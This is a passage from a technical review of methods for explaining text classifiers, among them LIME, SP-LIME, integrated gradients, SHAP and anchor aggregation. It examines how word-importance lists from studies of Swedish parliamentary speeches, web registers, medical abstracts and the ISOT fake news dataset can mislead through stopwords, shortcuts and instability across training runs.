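| Moderates, embeddings | expenditure area, budget bill, employment tax credit, unemployment insurance, tax increases | high-quality, beautiful, classic |
| Social Democrats, normalised LIME | the deliberation, moderate-led, kd, the tax cuts, the bourgeois parties | have, of, for |
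| Social Democrats, embeddings | budget bill, labour market policy, *samlingspartiet*, youth unemployment, tax cuts | together, u, lady |

The Swedish entries are mostly single words. "Kd" is short for the Christian Democrats, and *samlingspartiet* is part of the Moderates' full name.

Both scores put political vocabulary at the top, but neither is good evidence that BERT relied mainly on it. Normalised LIME ranks stopwords low by construction, because it divides a word's total score by the number of times the word occurs. Suppose the Swedish word for "one" occurs 10,000 times and reaches the top ten in 200 speeches, with a LIME score of 0.02 each time. Its total is 4, but its normalised score is only 0.0004. If "benefits dependency" occurs four times and reaches the top ten three times, with a score of 0.05 each time, its total is 0.15 and its normalised score is 0.0375. The political term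 ranks far higher, although it contributed less than a twentieth as much overall.

If the denominator counts every use of a word, stopwords are also ranked lower because LIME gives a word only one score per speech. A stopword that occurs ten times in a speech gets one score but adds ten to the denominator. The rule excluding words found in two or fewer speeches has the weakness that Monroe and colleagues described for minimum counts, and words that barely pass it probably make up much of the top of the list.

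LIME selects the words in each pool, but the embedding order doesn't use BERT's scores, so a word that barely influenced the classification of three speeches can outrank one that influenced hundreds. Any technical political term that enters both pools is likely to rank high in both, because its embedding is the same. This helps explain why "budget bill" is near the top for both parties. Saynova and colleagues suggest that each party uses the term in different contexts, which may well be true. The direction also doesn't separate content words from function words, since "beautiful" and "lady", which have meanings of their own, are at the bottom of these lists.

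Three of the top five Social Democratic words, "Moderate-led", "kd" and "the bourgeois parties", refer to political opponents. The cleaning was meant to remove such clues, and Saynova and colleagues acknowledge that it missed some. Another top word, "the deliberation", looks like procedural language. *Multilingual Power and Ideology Identification in the Parliament* (2024) warns that procedural wording in its own collection of debates can supply trivial clues to a speaker's politics. A stop list would leave these shortcuts in, as it would the names in the newsgroup lists.

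Some top words also name policies that the party opposes. "Tax increases" is a top word for the Moderates and "tax cuts" for the Social Democrats, probably because each party attacks the other's plans. A classifier that ignores context can confuse a topic with a position. *Analysing Austrian Parliamentary Speeches by Predicting Party Affiliations* (Sulollari, Karan and Roth, 2026) describes this mistake in a logistic regression model, which assigned speeches by a Social Democrat to right-wing parties when they mentioned "immigration", even if the speaker was in favour of it.

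### Stopwords in the SP-LIME examples

Ribeiro and colleagues also proposed a way to summarise a whole model with LIME, called submodular pick or SP-LIME. It selects a few texts and shows their explanations instead of ranking words. First it calculates an importance for every word:

importance(word) = √(sum over texts of |LIME score|)

It then looks for the set of texts whose explanations contain the words with the highest total importance, counting each word only once. Finding the best set is impractical for large collections, so SP-LIME adds one text at a time, always choosing the one that increases the total most. This guarantees at least 63% of the best possible total.

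Saynova and colleagues print the formula without absolute value signs, although the 2016 original takes absolute values when it builds its table of scores. Without them, a word with scores of 0.3 and −0.3 would have an importance of 0 instead of 0.77, and a word with a negative total would have no real square root. The omission is probably a notation error. If opposite scores had cancelled out, stopwords that counted towards both parties would have been less prominent in the results.

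SP-LIME selected 20 speeches. Eight of the ten words explaining the first speech were function words such as "is", "that" and "we", and the other two were "NATO membership" and "the coalition government". The explanation for the twelfth had more political content, including "deregulations", "tax cuts" and "the housing market".

This order follows from the formula. If "that" has a LIME score of 0.02 in each of 900 speeches, its importance is √18, or 4.2. If "deregulations" has a score of 0.1 in each of three speeches, its importance is √0.3, or 0.55. The square root narrows the gap, but a speech explained by common words still adds far more coverage at the start. Once the first few speeches have covered the stopwords, repeating them adds nothing, so rarer words begin to affect which speeches are chosen.

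Saynova and colleagues conclude that SP-LIME overemphasises stopwords. That complaint is fair from social scientists looking for policy differences, but less convincing as a criticism of how SP-LIME represents the model. By their measure, 1,789 of the 2,000 speeches had explanations that leaned towards general vocabulary. A first example full of "is" and "we" may therefore be closer to a typical explanation than a list headed by "poverty alleviation".

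### Totals, averages and a comparison with the background

LIME scores are hard to pool because each set explains a single text. Okeson, Caruana and colleagues point out in *Summarize with Caution* (2022) that local methods were not designed to give a global view, although common tools average their scores to get one. Van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas set out the assumptions behind pooling in *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models* (2019). The SP-LIME formula assumes that words in more texts matter more, which gives "the" and "and" a high importance even if each score is small. Averaging a word's scores assumes that the word has a similar effect wherever it occurs. Both approaches assume that a score of 0.1 means the same in every text, although scores depend on the prediction and on the number of words in the explanation. *NormLime* (2019) addresses this problem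 by using each word's relative importance within an explanation.

van der Linden and colleagues found that the SP-LIME importance did not reliably represent a model's overall behaviour and that their alternatives did better. *Optimal Local Explainer Aggregation for Interpretable Prediction* (2020) notes that the best alternative differed between their two-class and many-class tasks. Averaging, which closely resembles normalised LIME, won on the two-class task.

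It came last in a later comparison. Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2023), in *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations*, used the Anchor method instead of LIME. A word is an anchor if the prediction nearly always stays the same when other words in the text are replaced at random and that word is kept. For genuine (non-spam) reviews of toys, three ways of pooling the anchors gave these top words:

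| Pooling method | Top five words |
| --- | --- |
| Square root of the number of times the word is an anchor | not, but, it, the, disappointment |
| Share of the word's occurrences in which it is an anchor | narrower, tipping, expanding, mouths, stains |
| Anchor rate compared with background rate | not, but, disappointment, broke, small |

The square root favours common words and the average favours rare ones, as with the difference in proportions and the log-odds ratio in the Senate. Under the average, a word that occurs once and is an anchor that one time gets the highest possible score. The third method corrects for frequency in a way that resembles Monroe and colleagues' prior. With the setting that Mor and colleagues used, and before a final smoothing step, it amounts to:

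score(word) = 2 × share of all anchors − share of all non-anchors

If "the" makes up 3% of the anchors and 6% of the other words, it scores 0. If "broke" makes up 1% of the anchors and 0.1% of the other words, it scores 1.9. A stopword can still rank high if it is an anchor often enough, as "not" and "but" were.

Mor and colleagues tested each list by deleting its top 20 words from all the texts of a class and measuring how far the classifier's probability for that class fell. The average did worst, probably because few texts contained words like "tipping". In van der Linden and colleagues' test, every text lost its own highest-ranked words, so rare words had more chance to affect the outcome. Both findings can be right, because a word may be decisive in the few texts that contain it and still be nearly useless for describing the class as a whole.

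The square-root list did about as well in the deletion test as the new method, even though it contains the stopwords "it" and "the". Mor and colleagues still prefer their own lists because they consider them more useful to readers. That preference is reasonable, but the deletion test gives little reason to think that the lists with fewer stopwords reflect the model better.

Another option is to choose explanations instead of words, as *ExplainReduce* (2025) does. It selects a small set of local explanations that can stand in for the rest, and it matched or beat SP-LIME at reproducing the original model's predictions. All methods that start from LIME can be unstable. *Regional Explanations* (2026) lists several studies in which LIME gave different results from one run to the next because it alters the texts at random. Retraining the classifier can also change the words.

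### The gap between 88% and 79%

Saynova and colleagues also checked whether BERT was more often right when political terms explained its decision. For each speech, they added up the embedding scores of the ten words in its explanation. A positive sum meant the explanation leaned towards political terms.

| Explanation leans towards | Speeches | Correct | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Political terms | 211 | 186 | 88.15% |
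| General words | 1,789 | 1,413 | 78.98% |

The gap is 9 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 14 points if the speeches were independent, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The type of explanation may therefore help show which predictions to trust more. But 88% of BERT's correct answers were in the second group, so political terms did not account for most of its success. Many of the general words in those explanations must have carried a real signal, because accuracy there would otherwise have been nearer 50%.

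The comparison can't show that relying on political terms made BERT more accurate, because the two groups of speeches may differ in other ways. The parties disagree sharply over taxes and employment, so speeches on those subjects may be easier to classify whichever words BERT uses. Leftover references to opponents could also make speeches easier to classify. For example, *Samlingspartiet* nearly reveals the speaker's party, and because it is third on the embedding list for the Social Democrats, an explanation containing it is more likely to count as political.

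The speaker's role in parliament is another possible confounder. One speech that SP-LIME picked was by a Moderate, and its explanation included "questions", "thanks" and "Minister of Trade", which probably reflect an exchange with a minister. Such words may identify the government or the opposition more than a party. Monroe and colleagues found that the word "vote" switched parties in Senate speeches about judicial nominations. Democrats demanded votes on President Clinton's nominees while Republicans blocked them, and Republicans demanded votes under President Bush. In Austria, Sulollari and colleagues found that parties' speech became more alike when they governed together.

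BERT may also have recognised individual politicians. Saynova and colleagues warn that a few frequent speakers could account for some of the stopword patterns, and they suggest that policy words may be more robust. But political terms can also identify a person, since a party's finance spokesperson might give dozens of speeches about the budget. Saynova and colleagues don't mention keeping each politician's speeches together when they divided the data. Sulollari and colleagues did keep them together, so the speakers used to test their BERT classifier were not in its training data. They excluded the tenth of speakers who spoke least and averaged the classifier's predictions over all of each remaining speaker's speeches. This identified the correct party, out of nine, for 88.6% of those speakers. They also found that politicians who switched parties usually changed their way of speaking only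 after the switch. Both results suggest that parties have a language of their own, beyond the habits of individual members.

A more direct test would change the words and keep the rest of the speech the same. Mor and colleagues did this with their toy reviews by adding a sentence to every review with the opposite label. Adding "It is just a small item" cut accuracy by 60%, while the same sentence with "usual" in place of "small" cut it by 8%. Adding "benefits dependency" to Social Democratic speeches, then comparing the effect with that of adding a common word to the same speeches, would show much more about what BERT uses than the accuracy gap does.

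## Web page types: how far the ranking changes when the model is retrained

The political word lists of Saynova and colleagues come from one trained BERT model. Training involves chance, so a second run on the same speeches could have produced an equally accurate model with different top words. Rönnqvist, Myntti and colleagues tested this in *Explaining Classes through Stable Word Attributions* (2022) by training the same kind of classifier 100 times.

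The study used 38,760 English texts from the Corpus of Online Registers of English, a sample of the searchable web. A register is a kind of text tied to a situation or purpose. The corpus has eight main registers: narrative, opinion, how-to, interactive discussion, informational description, informational persuasion, lyrical and spoken. Some texts belong to more than one. The classifier was XLM-R, a neural language model pretrained on many languages. Its average F1 was 68%, with scores ranging from 82% for lyrical texts to 26% for spoken ones.

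### Integrated gradients

The researchers scored the words in each text with integrated gradients, a method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) designed in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* to fix a weakness of ordinary gradients. The gradient at the text itself can be zero if the output has levelled off. Suppose x measures the praise in a review and the output is the smaller of x and 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so the praise gets no credit, although the output would fall from 1 to 0 without it.

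Integrated gradients starts from a baseline, an input that should carry no information. It averages the slope along the straight line from the baseline to the text and multiplies that average by the distance travelled:

attribution(i) = (x_i − b_i) × ∫ from 0 to 1 of [∂F(b + α × (x − b)) ÷ ∂x_i] dα

F is the classifier's output, x_i is one number in the input, b_i is the corresponding number in the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the text. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second. The average slope is 0.5, so the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1. The attributions for a text always add up to the difference between its output and the baseline's output. Software approximates the integral by adding up the slopes at 20 to 300 points.

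The baseline is harder to choose for text than for images, where a black picture often works. Sundararajan and colleagues set all the word embeddings to zero, while Rönnqvist and colleagues repeated a placeholder token to the length of the text. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) describes a variant that masks one word at a time and keeps the others fixed. Another variant follows a curved path, because points on a straight line between two words do not represent real text. Several sets of mathematical requirements single out the straight-line version, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that each set fixes the path and the class of methods in advance.

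### From 100 models to one list

Rönnqvist and colleagues turned the scores into a list for each type as follows:

1. Split the texts at random, with about two-thirds for training and the rest for validation, and train a fresh copy of the classifier.
2. Calculate integrated gradients for the validation texts that the classifier labels correctly. Add up the numbers for each token and rescale them so that the squares of a text's scores sum to 1. A word that spans several tokens gets the highest of their scores.
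3. Keep the 20 top-scoring words in each text and average each word's scores within each type.
4. Repeat the first three steps 100 times.
5. Keep the words selected in at least 70% of runs. Drop words found in fewer than five texts and tokens without letters, then rank the rest by average score.

A word's selection frequency is the share of runs that select it. Without a filter on this frequency, the top ten words for informational description were "lollies", "verdant", "especially", "endorsing", "forebears", "equations", "gerald", "colin", "indy" and "exaggerating". Their scores ranged from 0.79 to 0.93, but "colin" appeared in only three runs and each of the others in one. The first word to pass the filter was "abstract", which ranked 45th with a score of 0.56 and appeared in 98% of runs. To collect 100 stable words for a type, the researchers had to go through the first 22,940 candidates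 on average, with a range from 1,775 for the easiest type to 67,859 for the hardest.

The classifier's accuracy did not reflect this. F1 for informational description varied less between runs than for any other type, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points.

Averaging is part of the problem, as it was with LIME scores and anchors. The squares of a text's scores sum to 1, so a word with a score of 0.93 accounts for 86% of that sum. A word that dominates a single text can therefore outrank "abstract", whose score is averaged over many texts.

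Because the splits are random, the filter also removes rare words. A word that occurs in only one text is in the validation set in about 33% of runs, so it would almost certainly fail the 70% test even if every model treated it identically. For a word that occurs in three texts, the chance that at least one of them is in the validation set is 1 − 0.67³, or 70%. The figure of 22,940 therefore does not separate the effect of rarity from the effect of disagreement between models.

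### Changing only the random seed

In *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024) trained CamemBERT, a French language model, 200 times on the same 8,000 press articles to distinguish news from opinion. Only the random seed changed between runs. It determines the starting weights of the final layers, the order of the articles and which neurons were temporarily switched off during training. Accuracy ranged from 93.1% to 96.6%.

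They then used layer-wise relevance propagation to score the words in two short news passages. The correlation between different models' scores was about 0.15 for one passage and 0.39 for the other, where 1 would mean identical explanations. Limiting the comparison to models with nearly equal accuracy made little difference. In one example, three models all correctly labelled the passage as news, but two highlighted mainly punctuation and conjunctions, while the third highlighted nouns such as "parties" and "government". Someone who saw only one model's highlights would conclude that the classifier relied on structure or on subject, depending on which model it was.

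The instability seems to be worse when a class has no word of its own. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, trained models on ten-word sentences that contained "John" in one class and "James" in the other. The explanations hardly changed between seeds. When a random word replaced "James", the models could still classify perfectly by checking for "John", but their explanations for the other class became less stable. The correlation between one model's scores and the average of the others fell to about 0.7. Averaging cancels much of the noise, so this corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.5 between two individual models.

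Loncour and colleagues also found more stable explanations for models that classify abstracts as astrophysics or mathematics than for models that classify articles as news or opinion. They suggest that the two sciences have more distinctive vocabularies, although the two sets of texts also differed in length and language. Classifying web pages by type is probably closer to the news and opinion task, since a narrative and an opinion piece can be about the same football match.

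No word for spoken texts passed the 70% test. Rönnqvist and colleagues link this to the small number of examples, but there were almost as few lyrical texts (512, against 470 spoken), and they still produced a stable list headed by "lyrics". Part of the reason may be that spoken texts have no such marker word. The classifier was also bad at recognising spoken texts, and the method uses only correctly classified ones.

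When words are correlated, as "edge" and "seat" are, a model could divide the weight between them in several ways, so some instability is hard to avoid. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are correlated. In a small test on film-review sentences, retraining a model with five seeds left the order of 14.5% of neighbouring token pairs unstable. That test used attention scores, which the formal argument doesn't cover.

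### Measuring whether a list is useful

For comparison, Rönnqvist and colleagues trained a linear SVM on the same random splits and ranked words by weight. They also made lists from average tf-idf values, without a classifier. These are the top five words for four of the types:

| Type | XLM-R, stable words | SVM | tf-idf |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How-to | how, howto, diy, recipe, recipes | how, tips, add, step, your | using, add, information, start, keep |
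| Informational description | abstract, storyline, faqs, faq, aspect | abstract, or, storyline, symptoms, used | information, research, number, using, available |
| Narrative | bundesliga, afp, nba, ufc, blog | said, we, according, comments, says | team, week, game, against, says |
| Opinion | review, weblog, psalm, feminist, tips | review, allah, truly, and, relationship | love, feel, let, doesn, god |

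The SVM's lists were more stable. Its top 100 words had an average selection frequency of 92%, compared with 74% for XLM-R, though its F1 was about three points lower. The selection criteria also differed. An SVM word had to have one of the 1,000 largest weights for a type, while an XLM-R word had to rank in the top 20 of a correctly classified text.

The researchers measured the quality of the top 100 words in three ways. Intrinsic distinctiveness is the share of a type's words that appear on no other type's list. Coverage is the share of a type's words that occur in an average text of that type. Extrinsic distinctiveness compares this with texts of other types:

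extrinsic distinctiveness = (coverage − coverage in other types' texts) ÷ coverage

All the figures in this table are percentages:

| List | Intrinsic distinctiveness | Extrinsic distinctiveness | Coverage | Function words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XLM-R | 82.57 | 44.27 | 10.08 | 12.34 |
| SVM | 91.43 | 39.94 | 10.53 | 15.71 |
| tf-idf | 29.86 | 43.92 | 10.37 | 15.68 |

An average text therefore contains about ten of the 100 XLM-R words for its own type. By the formula, it contains 5.6 of the words for another type, compared with 6.3 for the SVM and 5.8 for tf-idf.

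The SVM does best on intrinsic distinctiveness and worst on extrinsic distinctiveness. The word "or" gets the top intrinsic score if it is on only one list, even though writers use it in every type of text. Tf-idf has the opposite pattern because its lists share many words, but a word shared by two types can still be uncommon in the rest. Extrinsic distinctiveness seems the more useful measure, and XLM-R and tf-idf are practically tied on it. XLM-R had an advantage because the researchers tried many combinations of settings for it and compared these same scores to choose among them. None of the three measures tests whether XLM-R uses the words on its list.

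### Are fewer function words better?

The XLM-R lists contain about three fewer function words per hundred than the others. Rönnqvist and colleagues count this as an advantage, following a common view in corpus linguistics, the study of language through large text collections. That view makes sense for identifying topics, but grammar is part of what defines a register. *Register Variation Remains Stable Across 60 Languages* (2022) gives past tenses and third-person pronouns as an example of features that vary together. *Steering Large Language Models with Register Analysis for Arbitrary Style Transfer* (2025) explains that such features occur in a register because they suit its situation and purpose. Instructions address the reader, so it is reasonable that "your" ranks high for how-to pages. Function words can also help identify other classes, such as fake hotel reviews.

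Rönnqvist and colleagues themselves write that many of the SVM's function words fit established descriptions of registers, so it is odd to treat a lower share of function words as an improvement.

A preference for content words can favor words about one topic over words common to the whole page type. In the narrative lists, "Bundesliga", "nba" and "ufc" identify sports news, which must have been common in the collection, but a short story or a travel diary would contain none of them. "Said", "says" and "according" are closer to what narratives have in common, at least in news reports. XLM-R's lists contain far more proper nouns than the SVM's (13.77% against 6.34%), a larger difference than the one in function words.

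Stable words can also be shortcuts. "Monday", "Tuesday", "Wednesday" and "Thursday" are all in the top 15 for opinion, with selection frequencies of 97% or 98%. They may come from the dates on blog posts. "Wordpress" ranks high for narrative and "navigation" for how-to, probably because of text around the edges of web pages. Retraining on random splits can't reveal such words if they predict the type in every split.

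The shares of function words also depend on which words could enter the lists and how the researchers classified them. They counted adverbs such as "truly" as function words. The tf-idf lists excluded any word that occurred in more texts than half the number in the largest type, or about 18% of the collection, so "the" could not appear. The published XLM-R lists excluded tokens without letters, so they can't show whether XLM-R used question marks or quotation marks, which could be good evidence of a discussion or a news report.

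### Function words that come from the method

A function word or punctuation mark can also rank high because of the attribution method. In *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024) applied six attribution methods to a model for natural language inference and took the top four tokens from each example. About 10% of the tokens chosen by integrated gradients were punctuation marks and about 40% were stopwords. SHAP, described below, and LIME chose less punctuation. Nearly every example consisted of two sentences ending in full stops, so the punctuation could hardly have revealed the label. The researchers suggest that some methods find roughly the right part of a sentence but not the exact word.

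To test explanation methods for bias, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained BERT and a newer model, ModernBERT, on random sequences of "table", "the" and full stops. The labels were also random, so there was nothing to learn, and an unbiased method should choose each token equally often as the most important. On a scale from 0 to 1, the departure from this for plain gradients was 0.04 with BERT and 0.30 with ModernBERT, while for LIME it was 0.03 and 0.05. The bias therefore depended on the combination of model and method.

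They also trained both models to recognise statements of cause and effect, with F1 above 98%. LIME, applied to BERT, mostly highlighted verbs such as "produce" and "influence". Integrated gradients, applied to ModernBERT, highlighted some causal verbs but also punctuation, determiners and topic words. Function words and punctuation ranked high more often in texts without a causal statement, which have no marker word to highlight. This fits the result for sentences without "John".

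### Averaging SHAP values by class

SHAP, another common attribution method, is based on Shapley values from game theory. A word's Shapley value is its average effect on the output when the words of a text are added one at a time, in every possible order. In practice, SHAP estimates this average from a limited number of combinations.

Shapley values and integrated gradients can disagree even on a simple function. In an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, the output is the smaller of two inputs, which have values of 1 and 3 and baselines of 0. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input because it is the smaller one along the whole path. Under Shapley values, whichever input is added second raises the output from 0 to 1, so each gets half the credit. Both attributions add up to 1, and the researchers concede that preferring either is somewhat subjective.

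In *Explainable Collaborative Problem Solving Diagnosis with BERT using SHAP*, Wong, Bulathwela and Cukurova (2025) used BERT models to classify what students said while solving a problem in groups. For each class, they averaged each word's SHAP values across the test utterances and listed the 20 words with the largest averages, ignoring the sign.

| Class | F1 | Top five words, with average SHAP values |
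| --- | --- | --- |
| Building shared understanding | 0.624 | compare (0.81), therefore (0.69), radius (0.60), points (0.52), diagram (0.52) |
| Regulating scripting | 0.624 | hypothesis (−0.57), derive (−0.57), compare (−0.55), therefore (−0.50), cancer (−0.48) |

"Regulating scripting" means organising the group around the instructions for working together. The two classes have the same F1, but the word list explains that score for only one of them. Of the 20 words listed for regulating scripting, 18 counted against the class and the other two, both numbers, counted towards it. The researchers think the class may consist of ordinary conversation without distinguishing words.

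The list for neutral mood was nearly the negative-mood list with the signs reversed. "Huh", for example, scored −0.77 for neutral and 0.78 for negative. If the scores are based on probabilities that sum to 1, anything that raises one class must lower the others, so the neutral list adds very little information.

In the averages, "alcohol" also counted towards three classes, including evaluating the solution, because students working on a problem about the width of a road had started talking about drink-driving. The classifier was poor at all three classes, with an F1 of 0.185 for one and 0 for the other two. Like averaged LIME scores, these averages need a count beside each word.

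### Different methods, different top words

Methods can rank words differently even for a single text and a fixed model. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared the top 11 words that several methods chose from each text, using a neural network trained on AG News. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of the words appeared on both lists in the same position. Agreement was higher when order was ignored, reaching 61% for two closely related gradient methods.

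Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification*, compared five methods on medical abstracts. DeBERTa-v3, a later relative of BERT, had no training on these abstracts and classified them by judging which description of a disease category each one implied. The methods were SHAP, LIME, occlusion (masking one token at a time), input times gradient, and attention times gradient. The researchers took the top 20 tokens from each method and measured the overlap between every two lists with the Jaccard index:

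overlap = tokens on both lists ÷ tokens on either list

Two lists of 20 different tokens that share ten have an overlap of 10 ÷ 30, or 0.33. If an abstract had 200 different tokens, two random lists of 20 would share about two tokens, for an overlap of about 0.05.

| Category | Share of abstracts correctly classified | Average overlap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers | 85.7% | 0.335 |
| Cardiovascular diseases | 84.2% | 0.282 |
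| Digestive diseases | 76.7% | 0.299 |
| Nervous system diseases | 74.5% | 0.242 |
| General conditions | 6.0% | 0.171 |

The overall average of 0.27 means that two methods typically shared eight or nine tokens out of 20. The highest overlap was 0.529, between SHAP and LIME on the cardiovascular abstract. The lowest was 0.036, between LIME and occlusion on the abstract about a general condition, where they shared only one token.

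Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues conclude that explanations agree more in categories that the model classifies well. The accuracy figures come from 1,000 abstracts per category, but each overlap figure comes from a single abstract, which the researchers chose because it was correctly classified and contained clear clinical terms. A different abstract could easily change the order of the categories, so the link with accuracy is plausible but unproven.

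Agreement between methods doesn't guarantee a sensible word. All five methods selected "metastatic" for the cancer abstract and "liver" for the digestive one. For the nervous system abstract, which was about children's speech after corrective surgery, the only token they all selected was "flap".

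## A fake news dataset: what remains after the top words are deleted

A list of top words can stay the same across training runs and still leave out most of what a classifier could use. Researchers can test how much is left out by deleting the listed words, retraining the classifier and seeing how much worse it gets. Verma (2026) did this in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* as part of an audit of ISOT, a popular fake news detection dataset on which classifiers often score above 99%.

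The dataset has 21,417 real and 23,481 fake articles. According to *FakeSwarm* (2023), the real articles all came from the news agency Reuters, although ISOT, the research group that compiled the dataset, mentions "different legitimate news sites" as sources. The fake ones came from various outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. A classifier can therefore label nearly every article correctly by recognising Reuters, without any information about whether a story is true.

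### Three leaks

Verma's main classifier is a logistic regression on the tf-idf values of single words and pairs of adjacent words. The preprocessing removes stopwords and all non-letter characters, so numbers and punctuation cannot appear in a ranking. It also drops terms found in fewer than five articles or in more than 90% of them, then keeps the 50,000 most frequent. The tf-idf formula uses 1 plus the logarithm of a word's count, so ten uses of a word carry 3.3 times the weight of one.

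The audit reports F1 for the fake class:

precision = fake articles labelled fake ÷ all articles labelled fake

recall = fake articles labelled fake ÷ all fake articles

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The audit's best linear classifier labelled 3,560 of the 7,766 test articles fake, 3,536 of them correctly, for a precision of 0.9933. It missed 44 of the 3,580 fake articles, for a recall of 0.9877. Its F1 was 0.9905. Labelling every article fake, without using the text at all, would still give an F1 of 0.63.

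Verma looked for three leaks, meaning information that gives away the label but has nothing to do with judging the text:

- **Subject field.** Real articles have the subject "politicsNews" or "worldnews", and fake articles have one of six others. A classifier that saw only this field had a perfect F1 of 1.000.
- **Agency name.** "(Reuters)" occurs in 99.21% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones.
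- **Duplicates.** The dataset contains 6,251 duplicate texts, most of them fake. If they stay in, 19.37% of the test articles also appear word for word in the training data.

| Title and text, with | F1 |
| --- | --- |
| nothing removed | 0.9935 |
| agency name removed | 0.9886 |
| duplicates removed | 0.9865 |
| both removed | 0.9814 |

Verma attributes the fall of 1.21 points to removing all three leaks. However, the classifier in the first row never had the subject field, so the figure measures the effect of removing only the other two. The score without them would still be remarkably high if the classifier were checking facts.

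### Top words that reflect publishing habits

Verma lists the 20 single words with the largest absolute weights after cleaning. Four are the weekdays from Tuesday to Friday. Five are political ("obama", "hillary", "republican", "gop" and "minister"), and two are places ("america" and "washington"). Six are common on web pages ("video", "watch", "image", "getty", "featured" and "read"). The other three are "said", "like" and "just".

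"Said" and the weekday names count towards real. Agency reports constantly attribute and date statements, as in "the minister said on Wednesday". "Factbox", a label for articles that list background facts, also counts towards real. "Video", "watch", "featured image" and "getty images" count towards fake. The last two come from the labels and credits that websites put next to pictures.

Most of these are content words, but they reflect how a publisher works more than whether a story is true. A false agency report would still contain "said", and an accurate blog post could easily have a featured image. Like the email headers in the newsgroup posts, these words are shortcuts that a stop list does not remove.

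Other fake news datasets have different shortcuts. In *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets*, Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues (2021) trained logistic regression on the titles in FakeNewsNet, whose labels come from fact-checking websites. The top words for unreliable news were mostly celebrity names, such as "brad", "pitt" and "jenner". Those for reliable news were "season", "at", "2018", "the" and "awards". According to the researchers, most of the unreliable articles had clickbait titles about celebrities, while reliable titles covered a wider range of subjects. "At" and "the" may have ranked high because the reliable class had few distinctive words. In a dataset of Reddit posts, "2018" counted towards the unreliable class.

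Frequency filters can remove some of these clues. *A Stylometric Inquiry into Hyperpartisan and Fake News* (2017) discarded every feature that occurred in fewer than 10% of the articles, because most of the rare word sequences belonged to a single publisher. This rule would probably keep "said" because the word is so common.

### Deleting up to 1,000 words

Verma's deletion test has three steps:

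1. Rank the single words by the size of their weights, ignoring the sign.
2. Remove the top K words from the vocabulary, along with every word pair that contains one of them.
3. Train a new classifier on the remaining features and measure its F1.

| Words deleted (K) | F1 |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.9814 |
| 10 | 0.9758 |
| 50 | 0.9662 |
| 100 | 0.9600 |
| 500 | 0.9383 |
| 1,000 | 0.9263 |

A top-20 list for this classifier can therefore report the largest weights accurately and omit most of the usable signal. Still, the drop in F1 from 0.9814 to 0.9263 means roughly four times as many mistakes. Verma doesn't report what happens after deleting 1,000 words at random, so the test doesn't show how much more the top words matter than others.

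The signals overlap, so the deleted top words might also do well by themselves, and the result doesn't mean that they carry little information. Other results in the audit also suggest this redundancy. A vocabulary of 5,000 terms scored 0.9835, slightly more than the full 50,000, and titles alone scored 0.9265. With only 543 training articles, 2% of the usual number, F1 was 0.9334.

Koppel, Schler and Bonchek-Dokow (2007) used a similar procedure in *Measuring Differentiability* to decide whether two sets of texts were by the same author. They repeatedly removed the best features and used how quickly accuracy fell to measure how deeply the texts differed. By that standard, Reuters and the flagged outlets differ deeply, because their differences extend far beyond a few favourite words.

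Keeping the stopwords raised F1 from 0.9814 to 0.9828, or about ten fewer mistakes in 7,766 articles, which could easily be chance. This suggests that stopwords add almost nothing when the content words are available, though stopwords might still work well on their own. The comparison also leaves out some of the most common stopwords, because words found in more than 90% of articles were still removed, and "the" must occur in nearly every article of this length.

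Verma ranked the words only once. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, illustrate the weakness of this with a short review that calls a film "great" and says the writer "liked" it. A classifier that relies on "great" can classify the review without "liked", so an accurate ranking may put "liked" low. After "great" is deleted, a retrained classifier can use "liked" instead and do just as well. Madsen and colleagues therefore rank the words again after each round of deletion. In an artificial task with four interchangeable informative inputs, repeated ranking matched the best possible order of deletion, while a single ranking did worse. On ISOT, repeated ranking would probably make F1 fall faster, because each new ranking would place high the words that the retrained classifier used in place of "said".

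### Deletion with and without retraining

The deletion tests on newsgroup posts and toy reviews removed words from the texts and reran the classifier without retraining it. A small invented example shows how much retraining can change the result.

Suppose every Reuters article contains both "said" and "Tuesday", and no fake article contains either. The classifier gives "said" a weight of 1.5 and "Tuesday" a weight of 0.5, with a bias of −1, and labels an article real if its score is above zero. Reuters articles then score 1.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 1. Deleting "said" lowers this to −0.5, so the classifier gets every Reuters article wrong. A new classifier trained without "said" can give "Tuesday" a weight of 2 and get them all right.

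Deleting words at prediction time therefore tests the trained model, which depends heavily on "said", while deleting them and retraining tests the data, which contain the same information in another word. *GANMEX* (2020) draws the same distinction for image classifiers. Verma's results come from retrained classifiers, so they can't show how far the original classifier relied on its top words.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes two common measures for the trained model. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the output after deleting the top words, and sufficiency is the drop after keeping only the top words. If "said" is the only top word in the example, comprehensiveness is 1 − (−0.5) = 1.5, and sufficiency is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A good list should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency.

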